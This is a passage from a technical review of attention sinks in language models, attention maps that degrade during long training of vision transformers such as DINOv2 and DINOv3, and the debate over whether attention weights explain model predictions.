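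Their training experiments provide better evidence. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while longer training sequences generally produced more, even though the total amount of text was the same. Sinks are also more common in larger Llama 3.1 models. The share of heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention is 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Both trends fit the over-mixing account, but the trend with model size would also follow if larger models had more specialised heads, which are idle more often.

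*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines why the sink is usually the first token. Its account starts with the first token's attention output, which is not an average and so varies more than later tokens' outputs. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li and colleagues) had already linked this structural difference to sinks. Li, Jiang and colleagues trace the next steps in Llama-2-7B, where the unusual output activates a few feed-forward units with very large weights, which produce the huge components in the hidden state. Normalisation then gives the token an almost fixed key, and the queries of many heads align with it.

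Li, Jiang and colleagues created a sink at the eleventh token by preventing it from attending to earlier tokens. Amplifying the difference between that token's attention output and the average output also created a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. These tests used a trained model that already contained the large feed-forward weights, so they show what triggers a sink in that model but not why training produced the mechanism.

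Li, Jiang and colleagues also trained models with 152 million parameters in which each head's output was rescaled to a standard size. Sinks largely disappeared, and validation loss averaged 2.74 instead of 2.78 over four runs. This supports the structural account, but the learned-bias account predicts the same result, because rescaling enlarges even a tiny output, so a head can no longer keep its output small by attending to a token with a small value vector.

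The three accounts are partly compatible. A sink could give an idle head somewhere to put its attention weight, reduce mixing across the network, and form at the first token because of the causal mask. The accounts differ on which of these is fundamental. Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens of a GPT-2 model attend to one another, and the fifth token became the sink. No token in that model was restricted to attending only to itself, so a sink can form without that restriction, though the restriction may normally determine where the sink forms.

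The huge hidden state isn't essential to the sink either. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and added a second normalisation at the end of each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink rate barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) reports that, for ten prompts in Qwen3, a sink had formed by layer 3, but the extreme activation did not appear until layer 6. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that, during training, sinks cause the large activations rather than the reverse. In its account, sinks concentrate gradients on the first token, and large activations develop because they reduce those gradients.

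Different architectures may produce sinks in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes them to a combination of learned query biases, position vectors transformed by the first feed-forward layer, and the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no softmax attention. The sum-to-1 rule is a major cause of sinks in transformers, but it may not explain every preference for the first token.

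### What produces sinks during pretraining

In Gu and colleagues' standard run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then became more common. Public models with about a billion parameters also develop sinks during pretraining, but at quite different times. Gu and colleagues changed one part of training at a time. Percentages in the table are sink rates.

| Training condition | Result |
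|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Sinks appear later and are weaker, even with more steps |
| Different batch size | No effect |
| No weight decay | 15% |
| Standard weight decay of 0.1 | 18% |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 41% |
| Weight decay of 5 | 0%, and the model trains poorly |
| Much less training text, same number of steps | Sinks disappear |
| Random token in first position | 27% |
| Random tokens in the first two positions | 2% on the first token, 14% on the second |
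| Same token always in second or third position | The sink moves to that token |
| No prediction loss within an opening prefix | The sink is on one token somewhere in the prefix |
| Short attention window | No sinks |

Gu and colleagues argue that overfitting alone does not explain the loss of sinks in models trained on less text. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, doubling the training text from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the sink rate from 46% to 63%. Learning rates that were too low or too high reduced it. Sun and colleagues therefore treat sinks as a sign of successful optimisation, but only a rough one, because keeping the learning rate high until the end of training also raised the sink rate, to 57%, while making the model's predictions worse.

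Head size also affected the sink rate, which was 4% with 8 components per head and 46% with 128. Sun and colleagues suggest that larger heads can more easily separate the sink's key from other keys.

Data packing affects which token becomes the sink. Developers usually join documents and cut the result into equal pieces, so a training sequence can begin in the middle of a sentence. Barbero and colleagues found a sink rate of 65% in a model trained without a start marker and 91% in one trained with a marker fixed at the start of every sequence. When they tested the second model without its marker, the rate fell to 0.05%. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) placed a fixed token at different positions during pretraining. The fixed token became the sink when it was near the start, but the first token remained the sink when the fixed token was about 16 or more positions in. A comparison of checkpoints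 should therefore start every test text the same way as the training sequences.

### Gates and uneven heads

A gate after attention gives a head another way to stay quiet. The model calculates numbers between 0 and 1 from the current token's hidden state x and multiplies the head's output o by them, component by component:

o′ = σ(xW) ⊙ o

where W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. Sun and colleagues found that gates of this kind greatly reduced sinks, while gates based only on position or the original token embedding did not. The gate evidently has to respond to context.

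In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained models of the Pythia-410M design with and without such a gate. In the middle and later layers of the ungated model, attention to the first token rose sharply during training. The gated model largely avoided this rise. The final measurements were as follows.

| Measure at the last checkpoint | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
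| Attention to the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| Gradient at the first token's value, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |
| Largest activation | 320.0 | 67.4 |

The sink in the ordinary model was fairly weak. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier gating experiment in which first-token attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Their own comparison also tracks changes during training. It shows that attention, gradients and activations change together, but can't establish which comes first.

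Gating also makes attention maps harder to interpret in one respect. A head can have a clear, plausible map while its gate is almost closed, so very little of its information reaches the next layer. A gated model without a sink may therefore still have inactive heads.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, measured how unevenly models use their heads. For ordinary attention, they define a head's load as its average attention to everything except the first token. For gated attention, they use its average gate value. They divide the standard deviation of the loads in each layer by their mean. The result is 0 if all the loads are equal, and about 0.97 if four heads have loads of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

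In models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, this imbalance grew early in training and then levelled off. It rose sharply in gated models and more gradually in ordinary ones. Fu and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary models take longer because they first have to shrink the first token's value vector and direct attention to it, while a gate is available from the start. They note that the steps can overlap.

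Early load figures for ordinary attention need caution because they underestimate the contribution of heads that attend to the first token. Attending to that token still changes the output until its value has become small. Attention maps are also nearly even at the start of training, which gives every head a load close to 1, so the imbalance between heads necessarily starts near zero. Once the imbalance has developed, an average map combines a few active heads with many that mostly attend to the sink. The imbalance isn't necessarily useful to the model. When Fu and colleagues added a training penalty for uneven loads, the average benchmark score of their ordinary 2-billion-parameter model rose from 45.5 to 46.8.

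### Low entropy without focus

The apostrophe head in Gemma has low attention entropy both when it finds an apostrophe and when it finds none and attends to the start marker. Low entropy therefore doesn't show whether the head is active or idle. The same problem arises over training. In this invented example of one row at three checkpoints, the sink grows but the head's relative attention to the other tokens stays the same.

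| Checkpoint | First token | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.49 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| Any of these, first token removed | – | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.24 |

To remove the sink, we delete the first weight and divide the others by their sum. At the middle checkpoint, the sum is 0.20, so 0.10 becomes 0.50. Blocking the first token before the softmax has the same effect because, as *WISH* (2026) derives, it multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor. The rescaled row is the same at all three checkpoints, so the fall in entropy came entirely from the sink, and the head did not become more selective among the other tokens.

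The rescaled row is misleading as a picture of how much the head contributes. Let s be the sink's weight, v its value vector, and r the average of the other values using the rescaled weights. The head's actual output is

o = sv + (1 − s)r.

If v is close to zero, the output is about (1 − s)r, as Fu and colleagues show. In the example, the output shrinks from 0.8r at the early checkpoint to 0.02r at the late one, assuming the other values stay the same. The rescaled map would still show token 2 with half the attention, although token 2 now gets only 1% and the head's output is almost zero.

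Rescaling the weights inside the model as well changes the output to r, which differs from the original by s(r − v). *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) notes that rescaling can preserve the output well when the removed and remaining tokens have similar average values. A sink usually has a much smaller value, so rescaling would make the late output about 50 times too large, and deleting the sink without rescaling would be more accurate.

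A short value vector can still matter if the sink's weight is large enough. Suppose the other tokens' value vectors all have length 1 and the first token's has length 0.1. At the late checkpoint, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.098, and the other tokens together contribute at most 0.02. Most of the output then comes from the sink, even though the sink provides little information about the text.

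Sinks in later positions can carry information, because a causal mask lets them collect it from all earlier tokens. Fu and colleagues give punctuation as an example, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which sinks encode global information that affects a model's output. Removing such a token from an attention map could hide part of the computation.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested removing sinks from models that process both images and text, by editing the keys of image tokens that acted as sinks and leaving their values unchanged. In four models, the output stayed nearly the same, and much of the freed attention went to a sink in the text. Before the edit, the image token with the most attention was never in the relevant part of the picture, but afterwards it was there for 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. But in Gemma-4, removing the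 image sinks changed the output and did not make the attention map clearer.

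## Image models during long training

The description "sharp early, diffuse late" has its most direct support in image models. In several of them, heat maps pick out the objects in a picture at an early stage of training, then become noisy or drift into the background, even while the model gets better at classifying pictures. Many of these heat maps are not attention maps, however. Researchers have measured three different things:

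- attention weights, often those in the [CLS] row
- patch similarity, the cosine similarity between the final vectors of two patches
- [CLS] similarity, the cosine similarity between a patch's final vector and that of the [CLS] token.

High similarity between the [CLS] token and the patches at the end of the network is weak evidence about the attention weights inside it. All patches can become more similar to [CLS] at the same time, but a patch can gain attention weight only if others lose it. Attention weights also depend on the query and key matrices, which can give two similar vectors a low score. In addition, *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the normalisation step before attention brings the similarity between [CLS] and patch vectors close to zero.

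Models can also rank differently depending on the measure. Nozawa and colleagues tested models on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They scored the models by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is based on the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. A medium-sized model scored 62.2% and a larger one 58.1% when they used the last layer's [CLS] attention to separate objects from background. The larger model did better when they instead trained a linear classifier on the patch vectors.

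### Attention that moves from plants to background

*Zero-Shot Segmentation through Prototype-Guidance for Multi-Label Plant Species Identification* (Dourado Filho, da Silva Neto and colleagues, 2025) is the report of declining maps that concerns attention weights most directly. It describes an entry to PlantCLEF 2025, a competition to identify every plant species in photographs of vegetation plots. The labelled training pictures mostly showed single plants, so the researchers first wanted to find the parts of each plot that contained plants. They had no plant outlines to train on, and hoped that a vision transformer would learn to attend to plants as a by-product of another task.

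Each photograph was cut into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, and DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, turned each square into a vector. This copy of DINOv2 had already been trained further on plants, and its weights stayed fixed. A new six-layer transformer then processed the vectors, 1,024 per photograph at a resolution of 2,048 × 2,048 and 1,536 at 3,072 × 2,048. It had to output a table of 7,806 typical plant vectors, as many as there were species in the training pictures.

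At the lower resolution, the attention maps highlighted plants until about epoch 15. Attention then shifted from the plants towards the background, including the frame that marked out the plot. This shift coincided with the loss levelling off. At the higher resolution, the shift began after epoch 10.

Dourado Filho and colleagues suspect overfitting. This could have happened because the target table was the same for every photograph, so the model could reach a low loss by ignoring the photograph and always producing the same output. The loss would then do nothing to keep attention on the plants. The researchers think the plant knowledge in the fixed DINOv2 vectors prevented this early on. Those vectors may also explain part of the early success, because even a random head tends to give similar tokens similar weights. Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights, rose tenfold during training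 and could have made the maps more even, but it wouldn't explain a preference for the background.

The evidence is also informal, because the researchers judged the maps by eye. Each map was an average over all heads and layers, so individual heads could have become more diffuse or moved to other patches. All 16 configurations in the results used the checkpoint from epoch 10 or epoch 15. Without a score for a later checkpoint, it is unclear how much the change would have harmed species identification. Most image models have a target that depends on the picture, so they can't collapse in this way.

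### Better classification, worse segmentation

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, found that patch similarity declined during a much larger training run. Their main model has 6.7 billion parameters and learned without labels, mostly from about 1.7 billion selected web images. Its training combined a loss for the whole image, which acts on the [CLS] token, with a loss for individual patches.

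The researchers tested checkpoints by training linear classifiers on their outputs. One used the [CLS] vector to name the main object in an ImageNet picture, and another assigned each patch of a PASCAL VOC picture to a class. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, but segmentation on PASCAL VOC got worse after about 200,000 iterations in both the main model and a smaller one. In the main model, it fell below its early level.

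At 200,000 iterations, a map of patch similarity to a chosen patch was smooth and well localised. By 600,000, many irrelevant patches were also highly similar to the chosen one. Similarity between the patches and the [CLS] token gradually increased. The patch vectors fit the description "sharp early, diffuse late", but these results don't establish that attention weights became more diffuse.

In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this decline in all sixteen methods they tested. For each method, they compared the best checkpoint for segmentation with the last one. The last checkpoint can't score higher than the best, so small gaps could be noise, but the segmentation curves also declined late in training. When they trained and tested the original DINO method on the same image collection, the final checkpoint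 was still 4.0 mIoU points below the best. They conclude that overfitting to the training data is not the cause.

Dai and colleagues also developed a score that predicts segmentation quality without labels. It groups patch vectors into clusters and calculates

M_inter − M_intra + λ M_dim.

M_inter measures how far the vectors are from the nearest other cluster, and M_intra measures how widely each cluster spreads. M_dim is the effective number of dimensions that the vectors occupy, exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total. The constant λ puts the two parts on the same scale. In DINO, the clusters became less separate, while in another method, MoCo v3, the vectors came to occupy fewer dimensions. Segmentation quality can therefore fall for different reasons, some of which might not make a similarity map look noisy. Choosing checkpoints with this score improved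 mIoU by 3.0 points on average.

### Repairing a model with its own earlier checkpoint

Siméoni and colleagues used an early checkpoint to restore the patch similarities. Let X_S be the matrix of patch vectors in the current model, each scaled to length 1, and X_G the corresponding matrix from the earlier checkpoint. The additional loss is

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between all entries of the two products. Each entry is the cosine similarity between two patches. The loss therefore pulls the similarities back towards the earlier pattern but leaves the vectors free to change together, for example by rotating. The method is called Gram anchoring, after the Gram matrix, the mathematical name for such a table of products.

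The researchers introduced the loss after one million iterations, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. They also tried feeding double-resolution images to the earlier checkpoint, then reducing its output to the normal size. The table compares the results. ADE20k is a segmentation dataset, and the last column shows errors in estimating distances in a scene.

| Earlier checkpoint | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k mIoU | Depth error |
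|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3% | 0.307 |
| 200,000 iterations | 88.0% | 53.6% | 0.285 |
| 200,000 iterations, double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7% | 0.281 |
| 100,000 iterations, double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7% | 0.284 |

A checkpoint from one million iterations gave worse results because its patch similarities had already deteriorated. This is good evidence that the early model contained useful spatial structure that later training damaged. Doubling the image resolution improved results further because it gave the earlier checkpoint more detail.

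Long training doesn't always cause the problem. Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller models for another million iterations to imitate the finished large model, and saw no loss of consistency between patches. They associate the decline with models above about 300 million parameters, but it can also occur in smaller ones. Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, reports a decline in the final layers of a DINO ViT-S model, which has only about 21 million parameters.

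### High-norm patches and registers

Another fault that appears during long training is easy to confuse with the one in DINOv3. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023), about 2% of patches in a large DINOv2 model had final vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm patches mostly occurred in uniform areas, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, and appeared as bright spots in attention maps.

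High-norm patches appeared only after the first third of DINOv2's training. In the finished 40-layer network, they began to stand out around layer 15. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them.

To find out what these patches contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single patch vectors to predict either the patch's position or the content of the whole picture.

| Prediction | From an ordinary patch | From a high-norm patch |
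|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

High-norm patches contain less information about their own location than other patches do, but much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses uninformative patches to store and process global information. A bright spot on an empty patch of sky can therefore mark a token that is important for the model's computation, even though the sky itself is unimportant. The first-token sinks of language models are different because they usually contribute little information about the text.

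The remedy was to add registers, learned tokens that correspond to no part of the picture and that the model discards from its final output. The model can store information in them instead of in patches. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, and the researchers used four in most experiments. DINOv2's score for finding objects without labels rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on the 2007 version of PASCAL VOC. The score of DeiT-III, a model trained with labels, rose from 11.7% to 27.1%. OpenCLIP, which learns from images and captions, fell slightly from 38.8% to 37.1%.

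Registers can improve attention maps directly. In Nozawa and colleagues' experiments, the large model's attention-based segmentation score was 49.7% without registers and 58.1% with them.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated much of the original analysis. They confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of the largest DINOv2 model, but found that bright spots in attention and high-norm patches don't always occur together. The next-largest DINOv2 model had a dominant spot in its attention map without a corresponding high-norm patch. Some small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP also had high-norm patches, so the size threshold in DINOv2 is not a general rule. They examined only finished models, so their results don't show whether high-norm patches always appear at the same stage of training.

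DINOv3 had four registers, and its patch vectors kept stable lengths throughout training, but the similarities between those vectors still deteriorated. This deterioration involves the directions of many patch vectors relative to one another, whereas high-norm patches affect only a few tokens. Registers can therefore fix high-norm patches without preventing the similarities from deteriorating.

### Why background patches resemble the whole picture

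Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute several of these faults to a shortcut they call lazy aggregation. An image label specifies what the picture shows but not where, and background patches often outnumber those on the object. Because attention lets information about the object spread into the background, the model can use background patches to represent the whole picture, and the loss doesn't penalise this.

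Point-in-Box measures [CLS] similarity as the share of single-object pictures in which the patch most similar to the [CLS] token lies inside the box around the object. An ordinary vision transformer scored 42.7%, and 41.5% with registers. ResNet, a convolutional network, scored 68.4% with the average of its features in place of a [CLS] token. A randomly chosen patch would also fall inside the box fairly often, so the absolute numbers should be read with some care. If the boxes covered 40% of the average picture, a score of 42% would be close to chance.

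During supervised training on ImageNet, classification accuracy rose steadily, but the transformer's Point-in-Box score only moved from about 0.42 to 0.44. By this measure, the maps were poor throughout, which is evidence against a general pattern of good early maps that later decay.

Shi and colleagues could also remove more than half of the patches from the input pictures, starting with those most similar to the [CLS] token, without reducing accuracy. In one case accuracy rose by 1.2%. Removing the least similar patches sharply reduced accuracy. The model therefore needed the pixels of the most similar patches least, which suggests that information about the object had spread into background vectors, rather than that the model recognised objects by their backgrounds.

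If global attention allows this spread, restricting it should help. Shi and colleagues limited attention to small windows in some or all layers of a small model.

| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| Layers 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

Localisation improved, but classification got worse. Larger patches, which reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%, had a similar effect in another model, where Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52 and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Both changes also affect what the model can compute, so the results support the explanation but don't isolate the cause.

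Shi and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing how the model forms the [CLS] vector. For each component, they averaged only the patches whose values changed least when they smoothed the patch vectors. In a model trained on images and captions, averaging all 196 patches gave a VOC segmentation score of 13.5%. Selecting 98 for each component raised it to 75.9%, while ImageNet accuracy went from 55.3% to 56.2%. How the model combines patches into the [CLS] vector evidently has a large effect on what those patches represent.

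Su describes the problem as semantic diffusion, in which information about the whole image leaks into patch vectors beyond what their location justifies. In his DINO model, early layers had higher Point-in-Box scores than deep layers, but their patch vectors were much worse for segmentation. A patch vector therefore has to encode what is present as well as where it is. Adding the [CLS] vector to each patch vector improved segmentation and largely removed the decline in the final layers, so global information can be useful.

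The two accounts are compatible, and the rise in [CLS] similarity during DINOv3's training fits both, but they explain the timing of the decline less clearly. Siméoni and colleagues suggest that the image-level loss gradually comes to dominate the patch-level loss, which could explain why a good early stage ends. Supervised training has no patch-level loss, so it might never have such a stage. But the original DINO also lacks a patch-level loss, and its segmentation still declined in Dai and colleagues' tests, so the balance between the losses is at most part of the explanation.

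### A test with sparse attention

Su tried to limit the leakage without restricting how far a patch can attend. He replaced the softmax in every layer with a function called entmax-1.5:

aⱼ = (max(sⱼ − τ, 0) / 2)²

Here sⱼ is an attention score, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights in the row sum to 1. Tokens with scores below τ get a weight of exactly zero, whereas the softmax gives every token some weight. Suppose one of 197 tokens has a score 2 higher than all the others, which are equal. The softmax gives that token 3.6% of the attention weight, and entmax-1.5 gives it 100%.

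Su trained four versions of the small DINO model for 200 epochs on ImageNet. One used separate layers for [CLS] and patch tokens, as *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* proposes. The first column of results shows classification accuracy, and the next three show mIoU on segmentation datasets.

| Model | ImageNet | VOC | ADE20k | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 69.50% | 42.80% | 19.85% | 36.79% |
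| Four registers | 70.03% | 44.34% | 19.52% | 36.00% |
| Separate [CLS] and patch layers | 70.04% | 46.22% | 20.51% | 36.45% |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06% | 48.78% | 21.97% | 37.87% |

Sparse attention gave the best segmentation on all three datasets and maintained classification accuracy. It gained almost six points on VOC, but the gains on Cityscapes and in depth estimation were modest. Registers and separate layers did better on some depth tests.

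The experiment used one small model and did not repeat training with different random seeds, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The table compares only finished models, so it does not show whether sparse attention improved patch vectors throughout training or prevented a late decline. Distinguishing between these would require segmentation scores for the entmax model at successive checkpoints. Because entmax-1.5 also changes how the model learns, the results do not show that a naturally sharp softmax map is better than a diffuse one.

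### Training that produces focused attention

Image models can also develop local attention when trained from random weights, as DeiT did in its first layer. Santiago Toledo and Martínez traced the local heads in their small models to one part of the training recipe. They tested three techniques in every combination on CIFAR-100. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels according to area. AutoAugment applies automatically chosen changes in shape and colour. Label smoothing makes the target slightly less certain. The table gives the shortest mean attention distance and the lowest normalised entropy of any head.

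| Techniques added | Accuracy | Shortest distance | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.53% | 0.316 | 0.551 |
| Label smoothing | 49.19% | 0.315 | 0.635 |
| AutoAugment | 55.22% | 0.254 | 0.763 |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.60% | 0.210 | 0.644 |
| CutMix | 55.12% | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 55.11% | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| CutMix and AutoAugment | 60.34% | 0.009 | 0.054 |
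| All three | 63.38% | 0.008 | 0.047 |

All the models trained with CutMix, and only those, had at least one extremely local head. AutoAugment may have slightly affected attention distance, but far less than CutMix did. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the model to recognise objects from parts of a picture, which rewards attention to local detail. DeiT's training recipe also includes CutMix, which may have contributed to the local heads in its first layer.

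AutoAugment and CutMix improved accuracy by almost the same amount when used alone, but only CutMix made attention strongly local, so better classification doesn't require more local maps. Even with all three techniques, attention became broader in deeper layers, and some heads remained almost perfectly even. The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the shortest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199, and on Tiny-ImageNet, where it fell from 0.301 to 0.244. The models had only 2.4 million parameters and one random seed each. The researchers measured attention only in the selected final models, so the experiment doesn't show when local heads form or how long they last.

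Nozawa and colleagues instead rewarded focused heads directly, with two additional losses. In DINOv2, a student model learns to match a teacher model's output for different views of the same picture. For the first loss, the researchers gave the teacher only the part of the picture inside a random box. The student received the whole picture but could use only the five of its 16 last-layer heads that attended most to the box. For the second loss, they hid the box from the teacher and kept only the student's heads that attended most to the area outside it.

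Each loss on its own had little effect on attention-based segmentation on VOC, but together they raised the score from 58.1% to 60.7%. Heads came to specialise in different parts of the picture. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 82.6% to 81.8%, so a model's attention maps can become more focused and more useful for finding objects while the model gets slightly worse at classifying them.

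They also trained a finished DINOv2 model with registers for another 50,000 iterations on ImageNet, which provides a numerical test of how its attention weights change.

| Training | Attention-based mIoU, ImageNet pictures | Attention-based mIoU, VOC pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| Continued with the ordinary loss | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Continued with both focusing losses | 61.6% | 55.7% |

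With the ordinary loss, the same additional training made attention maps better at finding objects in ImageNet pictures but worse in VOC pictures. Nozawa and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets, since the continued training used only ImageNet. Whether attention maps appear to decay can therefore depend on the test pictures. The focusing losses prevented the decline on VOC, so longer training did not make it inevitable.

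## Tests of whether an attention map shows what the model uses

To test how much a model's output depends on an attention map, researchers change the weights, remove heads or alter the input, then measure how the prediction changes. The map alone doesn't show this, whether it is clear or blurred.

### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with a single softmax attention layer. An LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, and the model predicts from a weighted average of these vectors, with weights set by the attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

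Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by the gradient of the output, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and around 0 for unrelated ones. For an LSTM on IMDB film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and the leave-one-out ranking. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM caused the difference, because its vector for one word can contain information about all the others.

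Next, they kept the trained model and its word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but a different set that highlighted "was" gave the same output, 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, a systematic search found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

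Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained attention layer had produced these alternatives. Jain and Wallace had searched separately for each text, where they could adjust many weights (179 for an average IMDB review) and had to preserve only one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. A second explanation is a problem only if explanations have to be faithful and not just plausible. A faithful explanation describes how the model actually reached its prediction.

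They ran three further tests on the same kind of model:

- They fixed attention at uniform weights and retrained the model.
- They trained adversarial models to match the original's predictions with attention as different as possible.
- They copied attention weights into a simple network that sees each word in isolation, to find out whether the weights were useful outside the original model.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of classification error and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

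| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, copied from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, copied from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

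On two further tasks with news texts, models with uniform attention scored within 0.01 of models with learned attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks because a model that hardly needs attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions. Language models with frozen random attention later succeeded on some tasks, similarly because those tasks hardly needed learned attention.

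The adversarial models partly confirmed the original claim. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries with clearly different attention and F1 scores about as good as the original model's. But the adversaries' weights were poor guides for the simple network on three of the four. The diabetes result is less convincing than the others, because the adversary that supplied those weights had fallen to an F1 of 0.690. The guide test also shows only that the LSTM's weights contain useful information about the words, not that the LSTM relied on those words in the way the map suggests.

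Later studies found that the result depends on the task and on which parts of the model can adapt. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports that very different attention caused a large drop in performance when the model's parameters were frozen, but not when a new model learned to work with it. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), adversarial training produced different attention for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that very different weights may be another valid explanation, a possibility that can't be ruled out without knowing the plausible explanations for a dataset.

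### Why weight and influence differ

Transformers have many attention layers, which creates further reasons for weights and influence to differ. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.6 and token B a weight of 0.1. If A's value vector has length 0.05 and B's has length 2, their contributions have lengths

0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

A is six times as bright as B on the map, but B contributes almost seven times as much to the head's output. The skip connection then adds this output to the receiving token's existing vector. If that vector has length 5, B's contribution changes it by at most 4%. Other heads add their own outputs, which can strengthen or cancel B's contribution.

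In deep layers, it is also less clear what A and B stand for, because each vector contains information from several positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each vector in BERT. The share from the word at the same position fell with every layer, although that word usually remained the largest single contributor.

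Brunner and colleagues also proved that different attention weights can give exactly the same output. For example, if the values of three tokens are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a row with equal weights gives an output of 2, and so does a row with all its weight on the middle token. When a text has n tokens and the value vectors have d components, each row can usually change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the head's output. In BERT, where the value vectors have 64 components, a text of 128 tokens gives at least 63 such directions. Rows with nearly all their weight on one token usually have less room to change, because the other weights can't fall below zero.

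Brunner and colleagues calculate what they call effective attention by removing the part of a map that has no effect on the output. It matched the raw weights less and less closely as texts grew beyond 64 tokens. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights peak at [SEP], a marker that separates passages, but effective attention does not. The alternative weights in the proof exist mathematically, but the model's queries and keys might never produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter identified a similar limit in the earlier experiments.

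### Value-weighted maps

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replace each attention weight with the length of the vector that the token actually contributes:

‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O.

Here W_V and b_V produce the value, and W_O is the head's part of the output matrix. In BERT, the length of f(x) typically differed from the head's average by about 22%. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. So for most words, weighting by value changes the map less than in the example of A and B.

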